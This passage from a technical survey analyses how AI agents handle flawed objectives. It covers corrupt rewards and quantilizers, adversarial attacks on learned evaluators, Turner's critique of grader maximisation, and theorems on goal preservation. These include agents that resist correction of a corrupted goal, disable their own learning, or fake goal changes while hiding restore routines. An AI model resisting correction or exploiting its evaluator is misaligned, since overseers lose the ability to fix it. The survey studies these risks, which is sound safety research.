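Engineers protect against unreliable hardware by running several copies of a calculation. Suppose three machines evaluate every plan, and each wrongly returns a huge score for one plan in a million, independently of the others. If the agent uses the middle of the three scores, it gets a false score only when at least two machines fail on the same plan, which happens for about three plans in a trillion. In a search of a billion plans, a single machine would produce about 1,000 false scores, while the chance of any false middle score is about 0.3 per cent. Averaging the scores would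 give no protection, since one false score of 999,999,999 would raise the average far above 1.

This calculation depends on the faults being independent. If a certain description always triggers the fault on one type of chip, three chips of that type will all give the same wrong score. The machines should therefore use different hardware and differently compiled versions of the program. Even then, a search of a trillion plans would produce about three false middle scores, so redundancy lets an evaluator withstand more searching, but not an unlimited amount. It also cannot correct a mistake in the written rule, since all three machines would apply the same rule.

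Designers could instead let the planner search with one machine and check only the chosen plan on the others. The search then does not select for plans that exploit errors in the other machines, unless the planner submits its next-best plan after each rejection. In that case, after enough attempts, it may find a plan that gets a false score from every machine.

Verification can give a stronger guarantee. A mathematical proof that the program returns the written utility for every input covers even the inputs that no tester would draw, so it holds however hard the planner searches. But the proof assumes that the hardware works, and it needs a written rule to compare the program with. Many evaluators, including reward models, have no such rule, because nobody can write down the correct score for every possible answer. Even where a rule exists, a proof cannot show that the rule expresses what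 the designers want.

### Rewards that may be false

Even without a proof, an agent might learn which scores to distrust. Everitt and colleagues examine when a reinforcement learner can do this. In their corrupt-reward decision problem, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. They measure the agent's regret relative to an agent that knows the true rewards. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that its reward sensor shorts out when it stands in the shower, and that the sensor then shows the highest possible reward.

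The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every world. Each possible world has a mirror world where a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, but a different corruption produces the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Its regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to the same total as any other agent's. If the worst possible agent has a regret of M in one of these worlds, that total is at least M, so every agent has a regret of at least M/2 in one of them. Without further assumptions, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes as the reward it gets in the shower.

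Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. The 2ε bound instead requires every error to be small, which would be false in all their examples. For example, the shower's observed reward is 1, but its true reward may be 0.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent large losses. Suppose a robot can move freely between ten states, at most two of which are corrupt, and the reward readings run from 0.1 to 1. One robot goes to the state with the highest reading. A more careful robot treats the readings as evidence about the true rewards and goes to the state it expects to be best, perhaps one with a reading of 0.8. For either robot, the same readings could occur in a world where its chosen state is truly worth 0.1 and the state with a reading of 0.1 is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, but once the robot settles in its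 chosen state, it gets 0.9 less than it could have on every step.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the robot gets the same reading every time it visits a state and so cannot learn whether that reading is true. The result concerns the worst possible world, and a careful robot with accurate prior beliefs would still do as well on average as its data allow. But treating reward as evidence gives no guarantee unless the robot has some way to tell which readings are false.

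Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an agent can find the best policy despite corrupt rewards if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which roughly means that false rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states. Their algorithm detects the corrupt states, after which any common learning method can find the best policy. It worked in two simple grid worlds. A gradual error would be harder to detect this way, and an agent that expects rewards to vary smoothly might also reject a real discovery that is much better than anything near it.

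### Evidence from other places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. The robot's only evidence about the shower therefore comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues consider feedback that lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

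Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the agent can find the true reward by majority vote.

Some sources of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A robot could hear stories about any situation in almost any place, and people could give it careful evaluations in a laboratory where engineers have made sure the sensors work. Watching people is less reliable, because an action mainly reveals the value of situations the person can soon reach. In one of the paper's examples, a robot misperceives a person's actions in one of two places, and nothing it sees in the other place can correct the mistake. It concludes that the person prefers the wrong place and stays there.

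The majority vote suits sensor faults, because a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect the robot's hearing in the kitchen. But if people wrongly believe that robots should stand in showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors in human judgement probably need different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good readings

If the agent has no other source of feedback, it can quantilize, which here means picking at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ and staying there. This works well when good states are common. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a fraction δ of the states are truly worth less than δ. With N states in all, the guarantee follows in three steps:

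1. At least (1 − δ)N states are truly worth δ or more, and at most q states are corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most q/((1 − δ)N).
2. The expected true reward is at least δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).
3. This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06. The agents that maximised observed reward or treated it as evidence could have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

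The team compared several agents in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, which favours high-scoring actions but keeps some randomness | 0.66 | 0.11 |
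| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer's results vary widely between runs, which its averages don't show. It picks one tile and stays there, so averages of 0.67 to 0.77 suggest that it settled on the corrupt tile in roughly 15 to 26 per cent of runs and got almost nothing in them. An operator who runs such an agent only once faces the same risk of getting almost nothing.

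Random actions do not provide the same protection as a random choice of state. Suppose one of a hundred actions leads to a good state and the other 99 lead to a corrupt one. An agent that acts at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that picks randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. The quantilizer's advantage therefore depends on how its model divides the world into states. If the shower counted as a thousand states, one for each place to stand, most states with high readings might be corrupt.

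### How robust learned evaluators are

Errors in a learned evaluator are often easier for a planner to find than an isolated hardware fault, which gives no sign that the planner is getting close. A neural network's score usually changes gradually with its input, so a search can make many small changes to a bad plan and keep those that raise its score. Researchers call an input designed to make a network fail an adversarial example.

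*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that every machine-learning system then doing a non-trivial task was probably vulnerable to a moderately well-funded attacker. Its most striking evidence is an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97 per cent of games. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the researchers could still attack it at 10 million search steps per move. The attack also worked on two other Go programs. These programs learn by playing against strong opponents, so one would expect them to be unusually hard to fool.

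Image recognition had a similar problem. The best ordinary system correctly labelled 91 per cent of the pictures in a standard test. The best defended system could guarantee a correct label for 77.8 per cent if an attacker made a tiny change to each picture, and for 54.6 per cent if the change was three times as large but still invisible to people. Such a guarantee comes closest to verifying a learned evaluator, but it covers only very small changes, and a planner can choose inputs that look nothing like the evaluator's training data.

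How much these weaknesses matter depends on how developers use the evaluator. The essay rates the risk as high when they train a system to score highly on a learned evaluator, such as a reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium when they train a system to imitate examples, because the system then gains nothing by fooling an evaluator. It gives the same rating to tests of finished systems. Developers don't train systems directly against these tests, but if they discard the versions that fail, they still select for whatever passes.

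Developers can also repair a reward model during training. If training produces answers that fool it, human raters will see some of them and mark them down, and the next version can learn from those ratings. This works if raters recognise the trick and a few ratings are enough to correct it, but not if the system learns to fool the raters too or finds new weaknesses faster than they can correct them.

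The essay's measurements date from 2022 and early 2023, and the models that now judge answers are much more capable. Greater capability often makes a network harder to fool, but it did not protect KataGo, which was already superhuman at Go. The FAR.AI team guessed that the problem had a 20 per cent chance of being solved before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance of being solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance of never being solved. Their standard for a solution would allow attackers to cheat a system out of some resources, but not to cause a catastrophe.

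### Turner's case against maximising a grader's score

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that designers should stop looking for evaluators whose scores an agent can safely maximise. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". The criticism applies to any design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor cares only about the score. If the score is the number of diamonds that a very smart person would expect from a plan, the actor cares about that person's expectations, not about diamonds. It gains by finding plans that the person would overrate.

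Turner compares two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to follow whatever plan his mother would rate highest for hard work. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that she would rate at 10 million, although she usually gives ratings of 8 or 9.

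Simpler goals do not solve this problem. A grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would also misjudge some of the plans a superintelligent actor could devise, so Turner blames the design rather than the complexity of human values. Trivial exceptions exist, such as a grader that gives 1 to one exact plan and 0 to every other. This grader cannot be exploited, but it is useful only to designers who already know what the agent should do.

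In Turner's alternative, an agent's values influence which plans it thinks of and which it pursues, but the agent does not try to maximise a score for them. Someone who likes sweets has many small habits of thought that lead to sweets, and losing one does not make the person pursue something perverse. An agent that values diamonds and can think about its own thinking would also predict that looking for plans that fool it would yield fewer diamonds, so it would have no reason to look for them, though it might still make mistakes.

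Designers might create such an agent by rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Their judgements would have to be right about the situations that arise in training, but not about every plan the finished agent could consider. If training reliably produced the intended value, this standard would be much easier to meet.

### Replies to Turner

Critics doubt that it would. Trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for showing it to them. If the agent comes to value pictures of diamonds, it will use all its intelligence to make them, and its designers will get no diamonds. Reflection gives it no reason to stop, because it is not fooling itself. Turner replies that values need not be perfect. This is convincing for a student who cares slightly too much about grades and slightly too little about learning, since that student will still learn a lot, but it is less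 convincing for an agent that values the wrong object.

Borderline cases cause trouble even for an agent with roughly the right value. Suppose a diamond-making agent thinks of a cheaper process that leaves a few impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. Even a saving of 0.001 per cent is worth a great deal across all its factories, so the agent will keep having reason to consider such cases, which puts its concept of diamond under much the same pressure as a grader.

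Other critics argue that a grader has to withstand only the actors it will face, and that it can examine an actor's reasoning and training history as well as its finished plan. It could also reject any plan that would make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, but the Go results make them more plausible.

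Part of the disagreement concerns how widely an agent searches. If someone draws 10,000 pictures from a program that generates realistic faces and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest, the result will probably be five faces. A search through every possible image would probably find one of the unrecognisable patterns described earlier. Similarly, a planner that picks the best of 10,000 generated plans is at most 10,000 times as likely to choose any given plan as the generator is to propose it. This is the quantilizer's limit with q at one in 10,000. A flawed evaluator can be safe if the generator hardly ever proposes plans that the evaluator misjudges.

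That protection weakens if the generator learns from the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator overvalues blue diamonds, the generator may learn to favour anything that makes diamonds blue, and may suggest painting them when it finds a bucket of blue paint. Turner's defenders answer that training can reinforce only what the agent tried, so a generator that never encountered blue paint in training has no particular tendency to use it. But a capable generator is useful largely because it can combine what it has learned into plans it has never tried.

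Some critics also worry that an agent with a narrow search would lose to competitors that search everything. Turner expects the opposite, because an agent that searches everything must spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own planner. Which agent does better probably depends on the task. A wide search is fairly safe when a program can check the result exactly, as with a mathematical proof, but much riskier when the evaluator is a learned model of what people want.

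## Whether an agent preserves, loses or repairs its goal

So far, the errors in an agent's objective have mostly stayed the same. But a capable agent may be able to change its own program, by editing the code or less directly, such as by influencing its operators. It could then remove an error, add new ones or replace its goal. Whether it has a reason to do any of these depends mainly on which utility function it uses to judge the change.

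### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost every self-improving system will protect its utility function from modification. An agent has to judge any new goal by its current goal. It would rate the change poorly, because a future self with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the current one. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend its future destroying what it now values, so it has a reason to guard against such suggestions.

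Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored function equals zero. If storing the function takes many resources, an agent might delete parts it never expects to use. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them.

Omohundro also doubts that designers could forbid self-modification, because an agent that gains from a change will look for ways around any barrier. If its designers made it averse to editing its own code, it could build a second agent to run the altered version. On this view, safety has to come from the agent's own reasons for keeping its goal unchanged.

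### Turning the argument into a theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent has such reasons. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what real agents can do.

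One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command, instead of a move, that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether it enters the command depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its modified policy (either gives the same result) | Makes its utility function return 1 |
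| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy, even after replacing it | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its modified policy | Keeps acting on its original goal |

The greenhouse agent that relabelled weeds as "crop" was hedonistic. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to give itself the maximum score for every possible future. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) overgeneralizes this conclusion to every intelligent system with a utility function. A realistic chess program rejects the command because its future self would win fewer games.

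The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing moves in the same way after any modification. All modifications therefore look equally good to it, and it may either overwrite its chess-playing code or leave it alone. Designers tend to build ignorant agents when they assume that a machine's actions affect only the outside world. For example, a Mars rover that doesn't allow for damage to its own computer might drive into a rock.

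The proof for the realistic agent takes four steps:

1. The agent's first policy is the best one according to its first utility function, u₁.
2. Suppose it hands over to a successor that would act worse, by u₁, after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this choice lowers its expected u₁.
3. Keeping the first policy would have avoided the loss, so the agent's choice was not the best one. This contradicts step 1.
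4. The successor must therefore also act optimally by u₁ in the situations it can reach, and the same reasoning applies to whatever successor it chooses.

The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but no rewrite lowers its expected u₁. Hibbard had earlier proved the weaker result that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This is true even for an ignorant agent, to which not modifying itself is one of many options that look equally good.

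According to the literature review by Everitt and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, can predict how a modification would change its behaviour, and has a utility function that does not itself reward modifications. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

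### A corrupted goal gets the same protection

The proof does not require u₁ to be the function the designers intended. If an agent starts with a corrupted utility function U′, it protects U′ for the same reasons. It will count a correction as damage, because its corrected self would score lower on U′.

The strength of this motive depends on the corruption. The table compares three errors in the greenhouse agent's utility function. It shows what the grower loses nightly if each error remains, and what the agent would lose, by its corrupted standards, if someone corrected it.

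| Corruption | Grower's loss if nobody corrects it | Agent's loss, by U′, if someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel charge of 20 and not 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| No mention of the bees, worth 60 points | 51.5 | 8.5 |
| Every sign reversed | 20 | 20 |

With the wrong fuel charge, the agent lays cloth, which it scores at 81.5. After a correction it would run the heater, which it now scores at 80. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, but only if doing so lowers its score by less than 1.5 points a night. If U′ is within ε of U on every outcome, the 2ε bound also applies in reverse, so a corrected agent would lose at most 2ε as measured by U′. A small error of this kind gives the agent little reason to resist correction in any one decision, though a loss of 1.5 points a night adds up to 1,500 over a thousand nights.

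The argument also implies that an agent may disable features its designers included on purpose. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want will want to stop learning, because it judges the later function by its present one. It may also remove a routine for trying unfamiliar actions, since those actions usually lower its expected utility in the short run.

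### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem assumes a perfect maximiser, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved what can happen to four kinds of imperfect agent in the same model. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, so an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 can obtain a total discounted utility of at most 1/(1−γ) = 100.

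| Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step t onwards | Example, with γ = 0.99 | Can it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 out of 100 for ε = 0.01 | No |
| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 out of 100 for ε = 0.01 | No |
| Discount factor γ lower than the correct γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*), where γᵏ = ½ | 867 out of 1,000 for γ* = 0.999 | No |
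| Choices worse than the best by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1/(1−γ) | For ε = 0.01: 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 500, 100 from step 918 | Yes |

In the first three rows, the agent still maximises perfectly, but with a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too little patience. It judges any successor by its own standards and gains nothing from a worse one, so the ability to modify itself does not raise the limit on the loss. Preserving its goal therefore stops the harm from growing, but also stops the agent from correcting the error.

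A constant limit can still be high. Suppose the impatient agent must choose between two futures. One yields 1 per step for 69 steps and then nothing, while the other yields nothing for 69 steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, each is worth about 50, and the agent chooses the first by a narrow margin. At the correct factor of 0.999, the first is worth 67 and the second 933.

The last row concerns an agent with the right goal and the right beliefs that doesn't always find the best action. Its plan at the start falls short of the best possible plan by at most ε. The proof that its loss can grow only so fast is short:

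1. Let δ be the value that the agent's later versions lose from step t onwards, measured at step t.
2. Discounting reduces this loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent considers it at step 1.
3. The whole plan loses at most ε at step 1, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit, a chain of policies in which each selects the next. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the chain can earn 1 at each of the first 917 steps and 0 from step 918 on. Discounted to step 1, the loss is less than 0.01, so the plan counts as nearly optimal. Heavier discounting makes the drop to 0 come earlier, and with γ = 0.9 it can come at step 67.

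An agent that can't modify itself has to make a new choice at every step, and the model assumes that each choice is within ε of the best. A self-modifying agent can hand over to a successor whose choices have no such limit. The bound also limits only the agent's expected loss. If a successor fails completely after one particular observation, which has a probability of one in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.01, which is still within the bound.

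This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. If the designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, they also lose at most 0.01. The result is a problem for designers who care about later years but discount them to make the calculation manageable.

### Goals that refer to the agent's own goal

A perfect maximiser may also want to change its goal if its current goal rewards the change. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein say that if any utility function is unstable in this sense, almost all are, because adding an unstable function to a stable one gives an unstable one. But they say nearly all the functions people would naturally think of are stable.

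Suppose the greenhouse agent gets a bonus of k points on every night when its stored utility function is blank. An agent that cared only about this bonus would blank its function at once, however small k was. If the bonus is added to the ordinary greenhouse rule, an agent that keeps its function runs the heater and scores 90. If it blanks the function, its successor has no preferences and, we assume, does nothing, which scores 70 + k. The agent therefore blanks its function only if k is more than 20. With a bonus of 5, the sum of a stable and an unstable utility function is stable, so the remark is false as a general rule.

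The claim is closer to true if every rewrite counts as instability, even one that leaves behaviour unchanged. An agent loses no utility by doubling all its scores, so it would do so for even a tiny bonus. A randomly chosen function that scores every detail of the world, including the contents of the agent's memory, would very probably include such a bonus. But the agent never gives up more of its other utility than the bonus is worth, so rewrites made for tiny bonuses do almost no harm.

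### Changing a goal to influence others

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's observations don't depend on its utility function. That assumption fails if other agents can see the function and react to it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe situations in which this would lead an agent to change its own goal. The strong orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

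They expect an agent to make such a change when it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of the function. Changing its goal can serve the old function because the change is itself an action, and it can be part of the best behaviour by that function if others reward it.

- **Promises.** An agent gains 10 if Alice cooperates, and offers her a reward that would cost it 3. Once she has cooperated, it has no reason to pay, so she doesn't believe the offer and the agent gets nothing. If it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she cooperates and it gains 7.
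- **Bargaining.** Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both have changed themselves in this way, neither gets anything.
- **Blackmail.** An agent that has publicly acquired a horror of giving in is a poor target.
- **Enemies.** A paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it arranges to be seen to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

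However, total honesty isn't always worth having. For example, an agent may have to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer weakness from its silence, and it loses the castle half of the time. If attackers know that the agent can lie, they can't trust its announcements, so they raid the fields every time, which may harm the agent less on average.

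An agent would gain even more by only pretending to change its goal, or by hiding a program that later restored the old one. Other agents know this and will look for evidence of a real change that is hard to fake. The changed agent also has a reason to search itself for such a program, because it no longer wants its old goal back.

A series of goal changes can end badly even if each one looks worthwhile at the time. In one of the paper's cases, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The quantities below are invented.

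| Situation | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the original goal | Score by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| War with the newcomer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Surrender to the newcomer | 0 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The original paperclip maximiser would join the alliance and, if the newcomer appeared, choose war. Once it has adopted the shared goal, it surrenders instead and ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. When it first changed its goal, it could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. But the rule might make its thumbtack-loving partner trust it less.

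These are thought experiments, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real agents would face such choices. An agent could sometimes get the same benefit from an enforceable contract and keep its goal. An agent that quickly became the most powerful would have little reason to change its goal. If an agent starts with a corrupted goal, pressure from others pushes that goal towards whatever they reward, which is an improvement only if they want something close to what the designers intended.

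### When an agent would repair its evaluator

An agent has reason to change its goal only if the change would serve its present goal, as repairing some faults would. One participant in the 2021 online discussion of hardware faults argued that an agent would want to repair an evaluator that wrongly gives a single possible world an enormous score.

An agent whose evaluator misjudges one world, W, can compare a future in which it keeps that evaluator with one in which it replaces it. Neither future is W, so the evaluator scores both correctly. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 0.9, W is really worth 0, and a repair reduces a future's value by 0.001. If the agent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of coming across W and pursuing it by mistake, keeping the evaluator scores 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and repairing it scores 0.899, so the agent makes the repair.

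The participant who had raised the problem replied that this works only until the planner finds W, which then outscores any repair. The result depends on whether the agent repairs the evaluator or finds W first. A person would suspect a fault in the evaluator long before finding the exact input that triggers it, but a machine that was much better at narrow technical searches than at thinking about itself might find the input first.

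The agent must also think about the fault only in general terms. If it predicted in full detail what would happen without a repair, the prediction might describe W. Evaluating that prediction would trigger the fault, and the agent would then rate leaving the evaluator unrepaired as an excellent plan.

Repairing this fault is compatible with goal preservation because it changes only one score. The wrong fuel charge is different because it also distorts how the agent compares correcting the error with leaving it. An agent can protect itself against errors of this kind only in advance. While its fuel charge is still 10, it has a reason to store three copies of the number and install a routine that restores the majority value every morning. If an electrical fault changes the charge in use to 20 overnight, the agent then has a reason to disable the routine, but the routine may run first.

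### Metagoals

Designers could also give an agent a second goal that concerns changes to the first. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls this a metagoal. Like Omohundro, he expects an advanced system to find ways around any part of its program that it can't alter.

Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, let d measure the distance between two sets of goals, and let c be a number below 1. The simplest metagoal asks the system to modify itself so that, over each period of length N,

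d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)).

Each change in the goals must therefore be smaller than the one before. If the first change has size D, the later ones are smaller than cD, c²D and so on, and the goals never move further than D/(1−c) from where they began. With c = 0.9, this limit is ten times the first change.

Goertzel doesn't expect the changes to shrink to zero, because random influences will keep disturbing the goals and leave a small, steady "tremor". The limit on total drift then disappears, because the metagoal compares each set of goals only with the previous one. A thousand changes of 0.01 in the same direction would add up to 10.

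He argues that the whole system would still settle down, because two copies that started in different states would move closer together on average. By a standard theorem about contractions, every starting point would then lead to the same long-run pattern. That would remove the original goal as thoroughly as any corruption, since a system that began with the intended goal and one that began with its reverse would end up alike. Shrinking changes also don't guarantee that two copies move closer together. If each copy's changes halve every time, one might move from 0 towards 2 and the other from 10 towards 12, and they would still be 10 apart.

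Goertzel calls his mathematics semi-formal and only sketches the proofs, so these results are less rigorously established than the theorems of Everitt and Tětek. He also lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, the distance measure might miss something important, or later self-modifications might gradually weaken the metagoal. In more flexible versions of the scheme, the metagoal and the distance measure can change too, as long as their changes also shrink.

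### Goals that grow back

The routine that restores the fuel charge works without asking the corrupted evaluator for permission. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 essay, proposes building whole goal systems on a similar principle. He imagines deleting the sentence that states a system's goal and watching what happens next, and distinguishes three ways of having a goal:

- A goal is **stored** if a sentence somewhere in the system expresses it.
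- It is **stable** if the system's deliberate self-modifications don't drift away from it.
- It is **possessed** if the system's ordinary processes rebuild it after damage, along with its control over behaviour.

In most present systems, nothing would restore a language model's goal if someone deleted it from the prompt. In Goertzel's design, each core value has its own region in the system's store of knowledge, which contains a statement of the value, the memories from which the system learned it and the links through which it affects decisions. If the statement disappears, repair rules derive it again from the memories. If it survives but no longer influences decisions, the rules reconnect it.

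A system possesses its goal only if a number measuring how far it is from holding that goal securely meets two conditions. The system's normal operation must lower the number, and damage must raise it only in proportion to the amount of damage, so that a small injury cannot raise it much.

Goertzel argues that a system needs both this capacity for repair and a checkpoint that examines deliberate changes. Without repair, forgetting and corrupted data slowly erode the goal, and without the checkpoint, a single approved change that is too large can destroy it. Whether many small changes add up depends on how fast the system recovers between them. Suppose changes and damage together add 1 to the distance each week. If repair halves the distance every week, the distance never exceeds 2. If repair removes only 0.9 a week, the distance grows by just 0.1 a week but passes 10 in about two years.

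Repair also uses resources, so an attacker could weaken a goal without altering it directly, by keeping the system too busy to repair it. Goertzel recommends reserving a minimum of computing resources for repair. The repair rules may also produce different goals from the same damage, depending on the order in which they run. He takes this as a sign that the system never had one definite goal.

Unlike the other proposals in this section, this one comes with a direct test. Researchers would copy a system into an isolated environment, delete the goal's statement, erase memories or cut links, and record how long the goal takes to return. This would measure the goal's "regenerative depth", the amount and kinds of damage it can survive. The researchers could then check the result against kinds of damage they had not yet tried. Goertzel says the mathematics is done but the experiments are still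 to come. His view that his own OmegaClaw agents can possess goals therefore rests on their design, not on a measurement.

A reader of Goertzel's essay objects that the distance measures only how far the system has moved from its present goal, not whether the move was damage or a justified correction. The checkpoint can't distinguish them either, because it compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair, regardless of the change's purpose. Suppose a greenhouse agent has worked for a year with the wrong fuel charge, and its records of past decisions all reflect a charge of 20. If the grower changes the number to 10, the repair rules may use those records to restore the 20. To prevent this, the grower would also have to find and alter the records and repair rules, and there would be more of them if the agent possessed its goal more securely.

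## Objectives left uncertain or open to correction

An agent that protects its goal from change is hard to correct. Designers who expect to make mistakes may therefore want an agent that treats its written objective as uncertain, or one that accepts corrections whatever its goal is. People have to write these safeguards too, so a small error might disable them as well as corrupt the objective.

### The written objective as evidence

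In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its written objective as evidence about the intended one. Their example is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer has maps of grass and dirt roads in mind and writes a rule that rewards reaching the target and mildly discourages grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the rule does not mention, so it may drive in if it follows the rule literally.

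The method calculates how likely the designer would have been to write this rule under each possible true objective. It assumes that designers tend to choose rules that work well on the maps they have in mind. The probability of choosing a rule is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the true value of the behaviour the rule produces on those maps and β measures how carefully the designer chooses.

Suppose the robot can cross a patch of grass or go round it, and the designer's rule makes it go round. Going round loses 1 point for the extra time. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that crossing the grass is harmless and that it loses 3 points. With β = 1, a designer would choose this rule with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88 if crossing loses 3 points, and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27 if it is harmless. The robot therefore raises the probability that crossing loses points from 50 to 77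 per cent.

The rule gives the robot no evidence about lava, because on maps without lava each rule works just as well whether lava is harmless or deadly. If the robot began by thinking there was a 5 per cent chance that lava would destroy it, it still thinks so, whereas a robot that took the rule literally would not consider the possibility.

The robot may still enter the lava if it assigns a 5 per cent probability to being destroyed there. If a shortcut through the lava saves 4 points and destruction loses 50, the expected loss is only 2.5 points, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible objectives and choose the route with the best worst-case score across them. In this example, a sample of 10 would miss the deadly-lava objective 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for a sample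 of 100.

The method also needs the written rule to have worked well where the designer tried it, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. If the designer's maps had contained lava but the designer had overlooked it, the robot would take its omission from the rule as evidence that lava is harmless.

### Planning for the worst plausible objective

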